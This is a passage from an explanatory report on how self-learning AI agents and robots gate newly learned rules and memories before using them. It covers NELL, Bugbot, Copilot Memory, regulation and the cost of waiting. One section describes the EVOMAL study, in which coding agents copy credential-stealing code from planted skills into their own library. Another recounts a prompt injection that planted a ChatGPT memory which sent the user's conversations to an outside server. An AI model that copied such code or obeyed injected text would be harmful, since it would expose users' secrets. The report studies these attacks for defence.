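D checks that the update respects fixed safety and tool requirements. Q is a review separate from the process that wrote the update. R replays the original task to see whether the robot succeeds again. H runs other tests with and without the update to see whether it improves results without creating new safety problems.

No update passed all four checks. In one study, the robot had no successes in 30 attempts with general advice about picking up and placing objects, and it had none without the advice either. In another, the researchers turned successful runs into instructions for the same tasks, and the robot succeeded in 1 of 30 attempts with them and 4 of 30 without them. If the instructions made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. Two narrower kinds of update failed when the robot replayed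 the original tasks, and one of them made the gripper open too early.

The gate correctly rejected updates that had shown no gain, but the experiment cannot show whether it would accept a useful one. OpenETA succeeded in only 8% of baseline attempts on the same group of tasks. A rule that doubled this rate would still fail a single replay 84% of the time, so this kind of gate would reject many useful rules. Each test provides too little information when the robot succeeds so rarely, so a designer would need more replays or a more capable robot.

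### Recorded cases and injected faults

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on recorded cases, so all the guardrails faced exactly the same decisions. But the recordings did not change when VEPA allowed or refused something, and no attacker could adapt to its rules. In the robot experiments, the robots' actions did affect what happened next, but the results varied much more. In *Evolving Skill Modules*, one method reached peak success rates of 23.3%, 70.0% and 73.3% in three runs with the same settings. A gate would need a very large effect to be distinguishable from this variation.

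These robot comparisons also took place in simulators. Chen, Huai and colleagues recorded two demonstrations on a real arm, but they did not test their gate on it. So none of these experiments measured how much real harm a gate prevents.

When researchers inject faults, they know for certain which candidates are bad, which they rarely know otherwise. They also choose how common and how severe the faults are. Suppose a gate stops every bad candidate and 22.5% of good ones. If half of all candidates are bad, about 82% of its rejections are justified. If only 2% are bad, about 8% are. An experiment with many injected faults could therefore make a gate look more useful than it would be in deployment, if bad candidates are rarer there.

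The LLM proposals in VEPA and OpenETA had natural faults, so their results are closer to what an operator would see. But the researchers didn't know in advance which proposals were bad and had to infer it from later cases.

In all four projects, the people who designed the gate also tested it. Outside checks would help catch errors like those Qin and colleagues found when they compared their robot software with its description. Modules described as handling separate phases of a task had each learned the whole task, and the shield had never run during training. *Governed Capability Evolution* comes from largely the same group but uses a different prototype, so these errors do not show that its results are wrong. Its ablation still deserves some caution because, for most stages, Qin and colleagues used existing logs to calculate the effect of removing the stage, and they reran only two of those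 versions to check the calculation.

### Planted skills that agents copy

A planted rule is harder to stop than an accidental fault, because an attacker can design it to pass the gate. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that write a new tool for each task and store it as a skill. Before writing a tool, the agent reads the five most similar skills in a shared library. The researchers put eight malicious skills among 232 harmless ones. Each malicious skill contained code that could steal passwords and other secrets, hidden in what looked like routine software that every tool needed.

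The agents copied the malicious code from the planted skills into their own new skills, then stored and ran those. They never ran the planted skills themselves. Wu and colleagues call this self-poisoning, and measure it by the share of tasks after which the library contains a new malicious skill that the agent wrote. Over 153 tasks, the rate ranged from 20.3% to 41.8% for six models, or 31 to 64 new malicious skills.

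The set-up probably raised these rates. The agent had to write a skill for every task instead of just calling an existing one, and the tasks were chosen because they involved programming tools. When the researchers used all 500 tasks in the benchmark, the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 41.8% to 25.8%.

A gate that inspects only what outsiders submit will miss the agent's own copies of planted skills, and it may also miss the originals. A list of forbidden names caught none of the planted skills, and a code scanner's detection rate fell to 25% after the attacker rewrote one line. A classifier did catch them, but it also flagged 47% of harmless skills, all of which would need human review if the operator sent every flagged skill to a person.

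Wu and colleagues had more success with an instruction that discourages the agent from copying such wrapping. It reduced self-poisoning to at most 6.7%, with no statistically significant loss in completed tasks. At that rate, 153 tasks would still add about ten malicious skills. In *EvoSkill Injection* (2026), telling agents to verify skills and resolve conflicts between them while answering reduced harmful responses, but the agents refused more requests and continued to create and store malicious skills. Timing may explain why these instructions were less successful, since they applied only when the agent answered, after the skill was already in its library.

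Wu and colleagues pair their instruction with a gate, which they call a signed quarantine, because the effect of an instruction varies between models. A signature is a cryptographic mark that proves who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. This kind of gate works only if the agent cannot sign its own skills, the library refuses everything unsigned, and nothing can enter the library by another route.

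Even then, a signature does not show that the code is safe. The approver, whether a person or a program, still has to recognise malicious code before signing. If the approver relies on the scanner or the classifier, it will repeat their errors. The quarantine also does not stop a malicious skill that the approver has signed by mistake.

### What remains after a rule is removed

Once a planted skill has produced copies, an operator cannot end the attack by deleting the original. Wu and colleagues tested this by having agents repeat the tasks. After each round, they replaced half of the library, apart from the planted skills, with skills the agent had just written. In one version, they also deleted all eight planted skills after the first round.

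Self-poisoning varied by model. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, it rose to 68% by the fifth round, even though no planted skill remained. It rose to 29.4% with Gemma-4-31B, held steady with Devstral-Small-2, faded slowly with GPT-OSS-120B, and disappeared almost at once with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7.

The self-poisoning rate is the share of tasks for which the agent retrieves a malicious skill, multiplied by the share of those tasks in which it copies the skill's code. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, these shares were initially 78.4% and 53.3%, giving a self-poisoning rate of 41.8%. This model copied more readily than any other, but it wrote skills for such specific tasks that the agent never retrieved them for later ones, so both the retrieval rate and the self-poisoning rate fell to zero. Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote general skills that the agent retrieved for unrelated tasks and copied again.

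The same thing can happen without an attacker. Removing the refund rule would leave in place the refund agent's later rule to close cheap tickets without review, because the later rule is a separate item with its own wording. A search for the original wording may not find it.

To remove derived rules, an operator needs to know what the agent was using when it learned each one. A record of retrieved skills helps, but it flags too many rules. In the *EVOMAL* experiment, the agent saw a planted skill in 120 of the 153 tasks, but only 31 to 64 of its new skills contained the malicious code. Deleting everything written after contact with a planted skill would therefore also remove between 56 and 89 harmless skills. Deleting only recognisable copies would spare the harmless skills but miss any copy the agent had rewritten.

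Rolling back to a version from before the attack requires no tracing, but the operator has to know when the attack began. Rollback also discards everything good the agent has learned since. If half of a skill library changes in each round, only about 3% of the original skills remain after five rounds, so a full rollback would replace nearly the whole library.

After either repair, it is not enough to test whether the original attack is blocked. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that such a test cannot show whether the repair removed the cause or only stopped the attack. The operator has to let the agent resume learning and watch whether the behaviour returns. In the test with Qwen3-Coder-Next, that would have meant continuing for several rounds after the last planted skill was gone.

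## What deployed systems do with newly learned rules

Wu and colleagues knew which skills were malicious because they had planted them. Operators of deployed systems have to work out which learned items are wrong, and they seldom publish what they find. An early exception is the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a Carnegie Mellon University program that started reading the web in January 2010 and was still running when Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues described it in *Never-Ending Learning* (2018).

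### The Never-Ending Language Learner

NELL collects facts, such as that Troy is a city in Michigan, and uses them to learn how to find more. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) describe a 67-day run in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*. They gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport, with 10 to 15 examples of each. Four components then proposed new facts. One learned phrases like "mayor of X", and another the layout of lists and tables on web pages. A third learned what the names in a category look like, including their endings and capital letters. The fourth learned inference rules, using an algorithm similar to FOIL, the method Blackbox used.

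Every proposal began as a candidate fact. A separate program promoted it to a belief if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components had proposed it with lower confidence. For the components that learned phrases and page layouts, the probability was

1 − 0.5ᶜ

where c is the number of phrases or layouts that had produced the fact. Three phrases give 0.875 and four give 0.9375, so a fact needed four phrases if nothing else supported it. The program also refused to promote a name into two incompatible categories.

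The components retrained themselves on the promoted beliefs, so a promotion changed what NELL would extract next. Unproven candidates could also affect promotions, because NELL could promote a relation between two names if each name was at least a candidate for the right category.

Carlson and colleagues drew 100 beliefs at random from each third of the run and had people judge them.

| Iterations | Beliefs promoted | Estimated share correct |
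|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

With samples of 100, the last estimate could be off by about ten points, but the fall from 90% to 57% is too large to be sampling error. Over the whole run, about 74% of the beliefs were correct, so roughly 63,000 were wrong. This version of NELL never demoted a belief, so the wrong ones all remained available as training material.

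Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. NELL found the easy facts first, so later ones required better extraction. Its mistakes also led it to make more mistakes. NELL had correctly classified cookies as a baked good, and from this it learned "X are enabled in" as a pattern for finding baked goods, though people write that phrase about browser cookies. The pattern produced "persistent cookies" as another baked good. The component that looks at the form of names also classified it as a baked good, because the name ended in "cookies", and NELL promoted it.

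The gate treated this agreement as confirmation. Two components that each make a particular error one time in ten will both make it only one time in a hundred if their errors are independent. But these two components had learned from the same belief about cookies, so the second added very little evidence. A gate that counts agreeing sources can make this mistake whenever the sources have learned from each other or from the same item.

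The errors were also concentrated in some categories and relations. Of the 14 Carlson and colleagues examined separately, most stayed above 90% correct for most of the run. Accuracy for card games fell from 40% to 20% to zero, in samples of 25, because casino spam had led NELL to collect strings of advertising words. Over the same period, the number of card games it promoted rose from 584 to 2,472. An operator who tracked promotions by category could have noticed that jump without checking whether any belief was correct.

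### What human correction did for NELL

Inference rules were the only items NELL learned that a person had to approve. After every ten iterations, someone spent a few minutes reading the new rules and approved 92% of them. One rejected rule would have led NELL to infer that any blog in the media sector was a newspaper in New York. NELL had given the rule a probability of 0.62.

This review could do little about the overall decline, because fewer than 1% of the beliefs rested on inference rules alone. Nobody reviewed phrases like "X are enabled in", although Carlson and colleagues point out that a person could label one in seconds. Labeling phrases would be a much better use of the person's time than correcting facts, since one bad phrase can produce many false facts.

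NELL's developers later allowed it to remove beliefs, and visitors to its website could report wrong ones. People submitted an average of 1,467 corrections a month over roughly the first five years. At the end of the 2010 run, NELL was promoting about 1,500 wrong beliefs per iteration, which took about a day. These figures come from different periods, but they suggest that corrections made after promotion can fall far behind new errors.

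NELL still improved at reading. Its developers tested versions from different years up to November 2016 and found that the accuracy of its most confident predictions had risen. By July 2017 it held about 117 million beliefs, but only 3.81 million met the standard for high confidence, leaving around 97% below it. Some errors persisted, such as classifying phrases ending in "layer", like "cloud layer", as positions in a sports team.

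This record supports keeping candidates separate, but it also shows that a gate can get worse while its threshold stays the same. NELL's threshold stayed at 0.9, but the phrases and layouts it used as evidence became less reliable, and the formula that converted them into a probability did not adjust for this.

### Agent Gym and approval by an expert

The person who approved NELL's inference rules could see each rule's wording and probability, but it is hard to tell from wording alone which cases a rule will affect. *AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud framework that tests which cases a rule affects before an expert decides on it.

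Agent Gym leaves the original agent unchanged and corrects its output afterwards. Suppose an agent that processes invoices rejects one from a plumbing firm because it has no order number, although the company does not require order numbers for emergency repairs. An expert explains this in ordinary language, and an LLM turns the explanation into a rule. A program then checks three things:

- whether the rule has a valid format
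- whether it matches the invoice that the expert was correcting
- whether it also matches other invoices in a sample of existing cases

If the rule misses the plumber's invoice, the LLM broadens it. If the rule matches invoices that the expert did not intend, the LLM adds a condition, such as a vendor name or an amount range, and the checks begin again. If the rule still has unintended matches after three attempts, the expert sees it with a warning. No rule takes effect without the expert's approval. Ordinary code runs this loop, so the LLM cannot skip a step.

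The framework also checks for overlaps with existing rules, backs up the whole rule base before each change, and records who approved each rule and for which cases. Maintainers can switch off a rule without deleting its history. Omran and colleagues add that some organisations may want a senior manager to approve a rule after the expert has.

They also claim that the loop guarantees a rule's correctness before a person approves it, which is too strong. The loop tests only where a rule applies, and only on a sample. If a rule wrongly matches 1% of invoices, a sample of 50 has about a 61% chance of containing none of them. Narrowing can also make a rule miss invoices it should correct. Once the LLM has added the plumber's name, the rule may leave the same fault in place for every electrician. Two of the three kinds of correction ask an LLM to work out the new values when the rule fires, so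 the expert approves an instruction whose results may vary.

Omran and colleagues do not report any use in production. They published a working open-source version for invoices, with tests that check that the software behaves as designed. They do not report accuracy before and after learning, or how many rules experts approved or rejected. The framework does not yet track how each active rule performs. Omran and colleagues propose adding this and reviews of rules that no longer match anything.

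### Bugbot's candidate rules

Bugbot, a deployed automated code reviewer from the software company Cursor, does have a candidate set. It comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that developers review before merging.

Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* explains that Bugbot learns from three kinds of feedback: developers' downvotes on its comments, their replies saying what was wrong with a comment, and human reviewers' comments on faults it missed. Bugbot turns this feedback into candidate rules and continues to evaluate them against new pull requests. When a candidate has enough evidence behind it, Bugbot promotes it to an active rule that influences its reviews. It disables an active rule that attracts consistently negative feedback. Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* describes both promotion and disabling as automatic, though users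 can edit or delete rules themselves.

Zhao does not say how much evidence a rule needs, or how Bugbot scores a rule that has not yet influenced a review. The scoring matters most for rules that make Bugbot comment less. If developers keep dismissing warnings about a certain kind of security hole because the warnings are tedious to deal with, Bugbot could learn to stop giving them. Once that rule is active, developers have no comments to vote down, and they may discover the mistake only if a human reviewer notices the hole.

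By the time Zhao wrote, more than 110,000 code repositories had turned on learning, and Bugbot had produced over 44,000 rules. That is about 0.4 rules per repository, so at least half of the repositories probably had none. The low average could mean that the gate is strict or that the system rarely finds anything to learn. Zhao also reports that developers now fix 78% of the bugs Bugbot finds by the time they merge the code, up from 52% in July 2025. He attributes that improvement to offline experiments, so it isn't evidence that the learned rules help.

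To judge the gate, an outsider would need to know how many candidates Bugbot proposed, how many it promoted and how many of those later failed. Cursor's announcements include none of these figures, and makers of such products seldom publish them. Even a count of disabled rules would leave out rules that fail silently. Public information therefore doesn't show whether Bugbot's candidate set stops many bad rules or hardly any.

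Some users want a person to make the final decision. In a request on Cursor's forum, *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, a user points out that the learned rules exist only in Cursor's dashboard and can contradict the rules a team keeps under version control. The user proposes copying each learned rule into a candidate file, having an agent compare it with the team's own rules, and letting a developer approve it through a pull request. The user also asks for a record that links each rule to the feedback behind it.

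### Checking a memory when the agent uses it

Copilot Memory, a feature of GitHub's coding assistant, stores facts about a repository, such as its coding conventions, and the preferences of individual users. The feature is in public preview. In March 2026, GitHub turned it on by default for individual subscribers, who can switch it off (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*).

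In an example from GitHub (2026), Copilot detects during a review that a developer has changed a version number in three files at once. It stores a repository fact that the three numbers must match, together with the file and line where each appears. New memories have no waiting period. At the start of a new session, the system adds the repository's most recent memories to the agent's prompt, with an instruction to check the cited lines before relying on any of them. If the code contradicts a memory, the agent is supposed to store a corrected version.

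GitHub's engineers considered a separate service that would resolve conflicts and remove stale entries in advance. They decided that it would be complicated and expensive to run, and that agents would still have to check memories when they use them, because developers work on several branches (parallel versions of the code) and a fact can be true on one and false on another. Checking a rule at each use has an advantage over a candidate set that tests it only once, because it can catch a rule that has become wrong since it passed that test.

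However, the check covers less than a gate could, because it confirms that the cited evidence exists but not that the conclusion follows from it. The three version numbers may have matched that day by coincidence. Similarly, the refund agent could have accurately cited the phone case, the mug and the socks, and its rule would still have been wrong about gift cards.

Copilot checks a memory after the memory is in the prompt, so it could mislead the model that is checking it. GitHub says that Copilot uses only validated facts, but its engineers describe the validation as an instruction to the agent. In Agent Gym, by contrast, a separate program runs the tests, and the rule has no effect until they finish.

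GitHub tested whether false memories would cause trouble by planting some that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents noticed the contradictions in every test, although GitHub does not say how many tests it ran. These memories were the easiest for the check to catch. A harder test would have used memories that drew false conclusions from accurate citations.

GitHub also compared agents with and without memory in ordinary use. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it did not. This difference is far too large to be chance, so memory made the agent more useful. The comparison does not show whether the checks helped, because GitHub did not report results for memory without checks, and because a merged pull request can still contain a fault.

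Copilot checks user preferences less strictly. They have no code citations to check, so Copilot uses what GitHub calls its "best judgment" to decide whether a preference still applies. Copilot's code reviews use only repository facts, not preferences.

### Approving, deleting and switching off memories

Copilot's command-line tool can ask for permission before it stores a memory. Since May 2026, the request has shown whether the entry will be a private preference or a fact visible to everyone who contributes to the repository, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). This is useful because one person's approval can affect a whole team. But the developer has to decide when the memory is first learned, while evidence about it is most limited and they are busy with something else. The permission also covers both storage and later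 use, which Chen and colleagues would treat as separate decisions.

When a user asks Copilot to forget a memory, Copilot votes it down, where voting is available, and directs the user to the page where they can delete it themselves. A repository's administrator can switch memory off, which stops Copilot from storing or reading repository facts but doesn't delete existing ones. On business plans, administrators can export users' preferences for an audit or delete them in bulk, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026).

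Copilot deletes memories that go unused for 28 days, but the period can restart each time it validates and uses one. A wrong memory with accurate citations could therefore last indefinitely. Copilot would also delete a correct fact about an annual release long before anyone needed it.

The table compares these arrangements.

| Learned item | When it can first affect behaviour | Who or what checks it | How it can be removed |
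|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Gym rule | After an expert approves it | A program, then the expert | Anyone maintaining the rules can disable it |
| Bugbot learned rule | After automatic promotion | Bugbot, using new pull requests | Bugbot disables it, or a user deletes it |
| Copilot repository fact | In the next session that retrieves it | The agent, using the cited code | The owner deletes it, or it expires unused |
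| Copilot user preference | In the user's next session that retrieves it | The agent's own judgement | The user or an administrator deletes it, or it expires unused |

Copilot's approach suits facts about code, because an agent can quickly read the relevant lines and a developer will usually review its work before merging. It would work poorly for the refund rule, because no file records whether customers should keep cheap goods, and the shop pays the refund as soon as the agent acts.

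### A planted memory in ChatGPT

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text in a web page or document ChatGPT was reading could cause it to save a memory without the user asking. In his demonstration, nothing restricted the planted memory, and an instruction in it caused ChatGPT's Mac app to send the user's later conversations to a server he controlled.

The memory stayed active after the conversation ended, until the user found and deleted it. In September 2024, OpenAI closed the route the app had used to send the data out. This stopped the theft Rehberger had demonstrated, but untrusted text could still create memories. He was testing the product and did not report that criminals had used the method on real customers.

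A citation check would have been little help here, because the memory came from a real document. A candidate set would have let the user see the new memory and its source before the memory affected another conversation. This protection depends on the user reading each entry, and a person who approves dozens of harmless memories may approve the planted one too.

### Learned changes under US and EU rules

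Regulators also have to decide how to handle products that change after assessment. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no new submission.

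In its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers for a plan that describes the intended modifications, sets out how the company will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Under such a plan, a company could, for example, retrain its tumour-detection software on images from a new type of scanner, provided the new version still detects a stated share of tumours in a separate test set. If a version fails, the company should not release it.

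In effect, the FDA authorises the gate in advance and the manufacturer then operates it. The guidance covers both automatic and manual changes to the software, but the manufacturer has to describe them beforehand, which is difficult when an agent writes its own rules. Garrone's method of verifying every version before release has the same limitation.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. A lender's system could create such a feedback loop if it learned only from approved loans, because it would have no data on which rejected applicants would have repaid. The article requires suitable measures against these loops but does not prescribe a candidate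 set or any other design.

Article 43 contains a provision similar to the FDA's plans. A change that the provider specified at the first assessment and included in the technical documentation does not count as a substantial modification, so it does not require a new assessment. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

Neither the medical device rules nor the AI Act would require the shop to test the refund rule before the agent started paying refunds, because the agent is not a medical device and is unlikely to count as high-risk under the Act.

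## What waiting costs and whether a gated agent still learns continually

No law requires the shop to test its refund rule, so the shop has to decide whether testing is worth the wait. While the rule is in the candidate set, staff keep handling requests that the agent might have settled alone. The length of the wait depends mainly on how quickly the shop learns the right answers to relevant cases.

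### How long a rule waits

Suppose the gate requires n labelled cases, the rule's condition matches v cases a day, and the system learns the right decision for a share f of them. The average wait in days is

T = n / (v·f)

The refund rule matches 4 requests a day. If a supervisor checks 10% of staff decisions, the shop gets 0.4 labelled cases a day. Collecting the 13 clean cases VEPA requires by default then takes about 33 days, and collecting the 58 required by the stricter setting takes 145. Any delay before the feedback arrives adds to these times.

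During the 33 days, the shop handles 130 matching requests without the rule. That number is n/f, so it doesn't depend on how common the situation is, but rare situations take much longer to produce 130 cases. For example, the agent might learn to freeze refunds when someone seems to have taken over a customer's account, which happens about once a month.

| Rule | Share of cases checked | Wait for 13 cases | Wait for 58 cases |
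|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap refunds, 4 a day | All | 3 days | 15 days |
| Cheap refunds, 4 a day | 10% | 33 days | 145 days |
| Account takeover, 1 a month | All | 13 months | 4.8 years |
| Account takeover, 1 a month | 10% | 11 years | 48 years |

Serious situations also call for a lower error limit, which lengthens the wait again. With a limit of 1% instead of 5%, the gate would need 68 clean cases at the median and 298 at the 95% quantile. At one case a month, 298 cases would take almost 25 years even if staff checked every one. Counting cases is a poor way to approve rules for rare emergencies, so someone with the authority to approve them has to judge them on other grounds, such as a formal check or an expert's knowledge.

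### When immediate use wins

Waiting costs nothing if the rule is bad. Let p be the chance that the rule is good, b the gain per use if it is good, and h the average harm per use if it is bad, both measured against what happens without the rule. Over the waiting period, immediate use does better on average when

p·b > (1 − p)·h

Suppose p is 0.9. If h is 5b, each use gains 0.9b and loses 0.5b on average, so immediate use is better. If h is 20b, the average loss rises to 2b and waiting is better. The break-even point is h = 9b. A longer wait doesn't change which option is better, but it increases the difference between them. Over 130 uses, immediate use would gain a net 52b in the first case and lose a net 143b in the second.

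For the refund rule, suppose each correct automatic refund saves $2 of staff time. If 15% of matching requests involve gift cards, the faulty rule loses $25 on those and saves $2 on the rest, for an average loss of $2.05 per use. Using the rule immediately is then better than waiting if the shop is at least 51% sure the rule is correct. If customers discover the fault and every matching request becomes a gift-card claim, the loss is $25 per use and the shop would have to be 93% sure. How sure the shop must be depends heavily on how customers respond to the rule, which it doesn't know in advance.

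This calculation treats every harm as something a later gain can offset. A shop can recover from a few bad refunds, but no number of quick replies makes up for publishing a customer's medical records. The gain and the harm may also fall on different people. For irreversible or very large harms, a designer can rule out immediate use of a new rule, however confident the agent is.

It also assumes that a bad rule stays in use for the whole period, which makes immediate use look worse than it is when someone would notice the fault early. With D uses before the shop removes a bad rule and N uses in the full waiting period, the comparison becomes

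p·b·N > (1 − p)·h·D

If the rule is wrong every time and the shop still checks 10% of cases, it will find the first mistake after about ten uses. With N = 130 and h = 20b, the gain is 117b and the loss is 20b, so using the rule immediately is now better. But a rule that is wrong 15% of the time would be used an average of 67 times before a check caught a mistake, which makes the gain and loss roughly equal.

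Conditions can also change during the wait, so a rule that was good when the agent learned it may be useless by the time the gate opens.

A designer can also set the gate's strictness by measuring this trade-off. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) describes a program that learns one party's exceptions to a published rule, with a gate that ran at two nominal error levels. The researchers chose the first, 0.05, by judgement. They chose the second, 0.2, because on separate development data it was the most accurate setting that kept false proposals below 5%. The nominal level was only a tuning parameter, so they measured the actual rate of false proposals separately.

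### The case for agents that never stop learning

If the environment keeps changing, any behaviour an agent settles on will eventually be wrong. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, build a definition on this idea. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Abel and colleagues take a set of fixed behaviours, which they call a basis, and describe an agent as switching between them in response to experience. The agent λ has stopped learning if, after some history h, it acts like one fixed behaviour λ_B from then on:

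λ(hh′) = λ_B(hh′) for every possible continuation h′

A continual learning agent never reaches that point. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents for it are continual learners.

In the paper's example, an agent moves between ten versions of an environment, each with different rewards and effects of actions. The version has a 0.1% chance of changing at each step, so it changes about once every 1,000 steps, and the agent is not told when this happens. One learner always adjusted its estimates by the same fraction of each new error, while another made smaller and smaller adjustments until it stopped. The first learner earned more reward on average because the second could not adapt to later changes.

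Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed agents face such problems. They give four reasons why a behaviour that worked at release may stop working:

- the agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when recommendations change what people like
- the surroundings change for other reasons, such as wear or the seasons
- people change the agent's goals
- situations arise that never occurred in training

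They say that if the agent still receives a trustworthy measure of its performance, it should keep learning from that measure. They exclude agents that already have a perfect solution, such as a program that has solved checkers.

One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor collects users' responses to the current model and releases an updated one every 1.5 to 2 hours. The system came to show 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of those they saw, so they accepted about the same number but had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. The figures do not show how much of the gain came from fast updates, because there is no comparison with the same system updated weekly.

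Behdin and colleagues consider the objection that a fixed, tested agent is safer. They answer that a fixed agent also becomes unsafe as conditions change, or else depends on people to step in. This is a good argument against never updating an agent, but it doesn't settle whether each update should take effect before anyone has tested it. Their argument also applies only where feedback is available and reliable, which is also where a gate works quickly. When feedback is scarce, a rule takes longer to pass the gate, but an agent that uses the rule immediately also takes longer to discover that the rule is wrong.

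### Gains from using rules after one case

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) directly measures what fast learning can gain. It tested customer-service agents on 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which another LLM plays the customer. The agents could search about 700 policy documents. A task counted as solved only if the bank's database ended in the right state.

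Each agent attempted every task four times, with the other tasks in between. After an attempt, it wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could look up the next time. In one condition, it saw only whether the attempt had succeeded. In another, it also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

| Model | Without memory | Told only success or failure | Shown corrections |
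|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

The figures are average success rates over all four attempts. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. Its successes rose from 9 tasks on the first attempt to 23 on the fourth.

A gate that required 13 new cases would have prevented nearly all of this. Each task appeared only four times, and Tablan and colleagues describe the tasks as largely independent, so a rule could rarely have gathered that many. The memory system screened new entries for malicious or low-value content but did not wait for further cases.

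The benchmark measures the gain b much better than the harm h. It scores a wrong bank transfer as a failed task, the same as doing nothing. Mistral Large solved 13 tasks without memory and still solved 10 of them with corrections, and chance could explain the loss of the other three. The feedback was always right, each condition ran only once, and the researchers were testing their own company's product. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can lose a large gain by waiting when situations recur and corrections are reliable, but it does not show that a bank should let its agent act on a rule after one case.

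### Measuring learning over a longer period

Success rates alone can mislead, because a capable agent may do well without learning anything. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measures learning by comparing each agent with a copy whose memory is wiped before every task.

Their tasks are coloured-grid puzzles, in which the agent has to work out how an input grid becomes an output grid. A stream of 200 puzzles contains 25 hidden rules, and each rule returns eight times with new grids. The agent can ask for up to eight examples and make up to eight wrong attempts, each of which costs one point. A puzzle it fails to solve costs the full 16. Let U be the average share of this budget that the agent uses, U₀ the share that the wiped copy uses, and U* the share that an agent with perfect memory would use, paying only the first time it met each rule. The share learned is

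L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

For example, suppose the wiped copy uses 24% of its budget, an agent with perfect memory would use 3%, and the actual agent uses 13.5%. The actual agent has saved half of what perfect memory could save, so L is 0.5. If the agent does worse than its wiped copy, L is negative.

After the stream, the researchers freeze the agent and test it on new puzzles with familiar rules and on 100 puzzles with rules it has not encountered before. They report the agent's savings on these tests as a share of the wiped copy's cost.

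| Agent | Share learned | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, standard memory | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, stored examples only | 41% | 44% | −2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, program library | 68% | 81% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, updated weights | 43% | 57% | 29% |

These results are from one run of the stream. Over three runs, the standard memory saved 25% on familiar rules, still only about half of what storing the examples saved. On new rules, only updating weights produced a saving clearly different from zero.

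The program library's gate takes almost no time. When the model writes a program for a puzzle's rule, the system stores the program only if it reproduces the examples, and runs it the next time that rule appears. An agent can therefore check new rules against past cases and still learn quickly, at least where an example shows the complete right answer and a wrong attempt does little harm.

The standard memory also allowed an unplanned comparison between rules that could influence the agent and rules that could not. GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down the rule for every puzzle type, but the software around it displayed only six entries at the start of each puzzle, before the puzzle's type was known. When a type returned, the agent used 10.6% of its budget if the right entry was displayed (40 cases) and 23.7% if it was not (114 cases). The wiped copy used 24.7% on returning puzzles, so stored rules that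 were not displayed barely helped. Lenton and colleagues did not assign the entries at random, but the difference is large.

### Learning in steps

An agent can keep learning without using every new rule at once. Under the definition of Abel and colleagues, an agent is a continual learner if it never stops switching among the behaviours in a chosen basis. Here, the basis contains the agent's behaviour under each possible fixed set of active rules. An agent that promotes a rule every few weeks qualifies if it never stops switching among these behaviours, because the definition sets no minimum speed. But the definition depends only on the agent's behaviour, so an agent that keeps adding candidate rules and never promotes any has stopped learning.

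This definition is easy to meet. Whether an agent meets it depends on the choice of basis, and even an agent that changed one rule a century would satisfy it. How far the active rules lag behind what the agent has learned matters more to a user.

In a stable setting, the gate adds a delay but does not reduce the rate of learning. Suppose the agent discovers one good rule a week and each waits 145 days. After the first 145 days, the agent promotes one good rule a week, with about 21 others waiting at any time. The gate does slow learning if each rule can be learned only after the previous one is in use. Ten such rules would take almost four years, even if the agent discovered each one immediately.

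Systems cited as examples of continual learning also change in steps. Cursor Tab users work with a fixed model between releases. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning, but they object that people usually decide when to retrain. An automatic gate answers most of this objection, but a gate that needs a person's approval for every rule does not. A busy service also has less to lose from a gate. At 400 million requests a day, Cursor Tab handles 58 in about an eightieth of a second.

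Tablan and colleagues provide some evidence that rules remain useful when an agent receives them all at once. They froze the memory that Claude Sonnet 5 had built and let Mistral Large read it without adding to it. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, higher than the 17.0% it reached by building its own memory with corrections. This shows that an agent can benefit greatly from lessons without changing its active set during the work. It is not a fair test of releasing rules in steps against using them immediately, because the two memories came from models of very different ability.

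Limiting the candidates to separate rules may also leave out a valuable kind of learning. In *Continual-ARC*, only the agent with updated weights became clearly and substantially better at unfamiliar puzzles. It had learned by imitating a stronger model, and part of its gain came from learning to use the software around it. If this result holds more widely, designers who want an agent to improve at new tasks will have to test whole model versions as well as individual rules.

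### When conditions change faster than the gate

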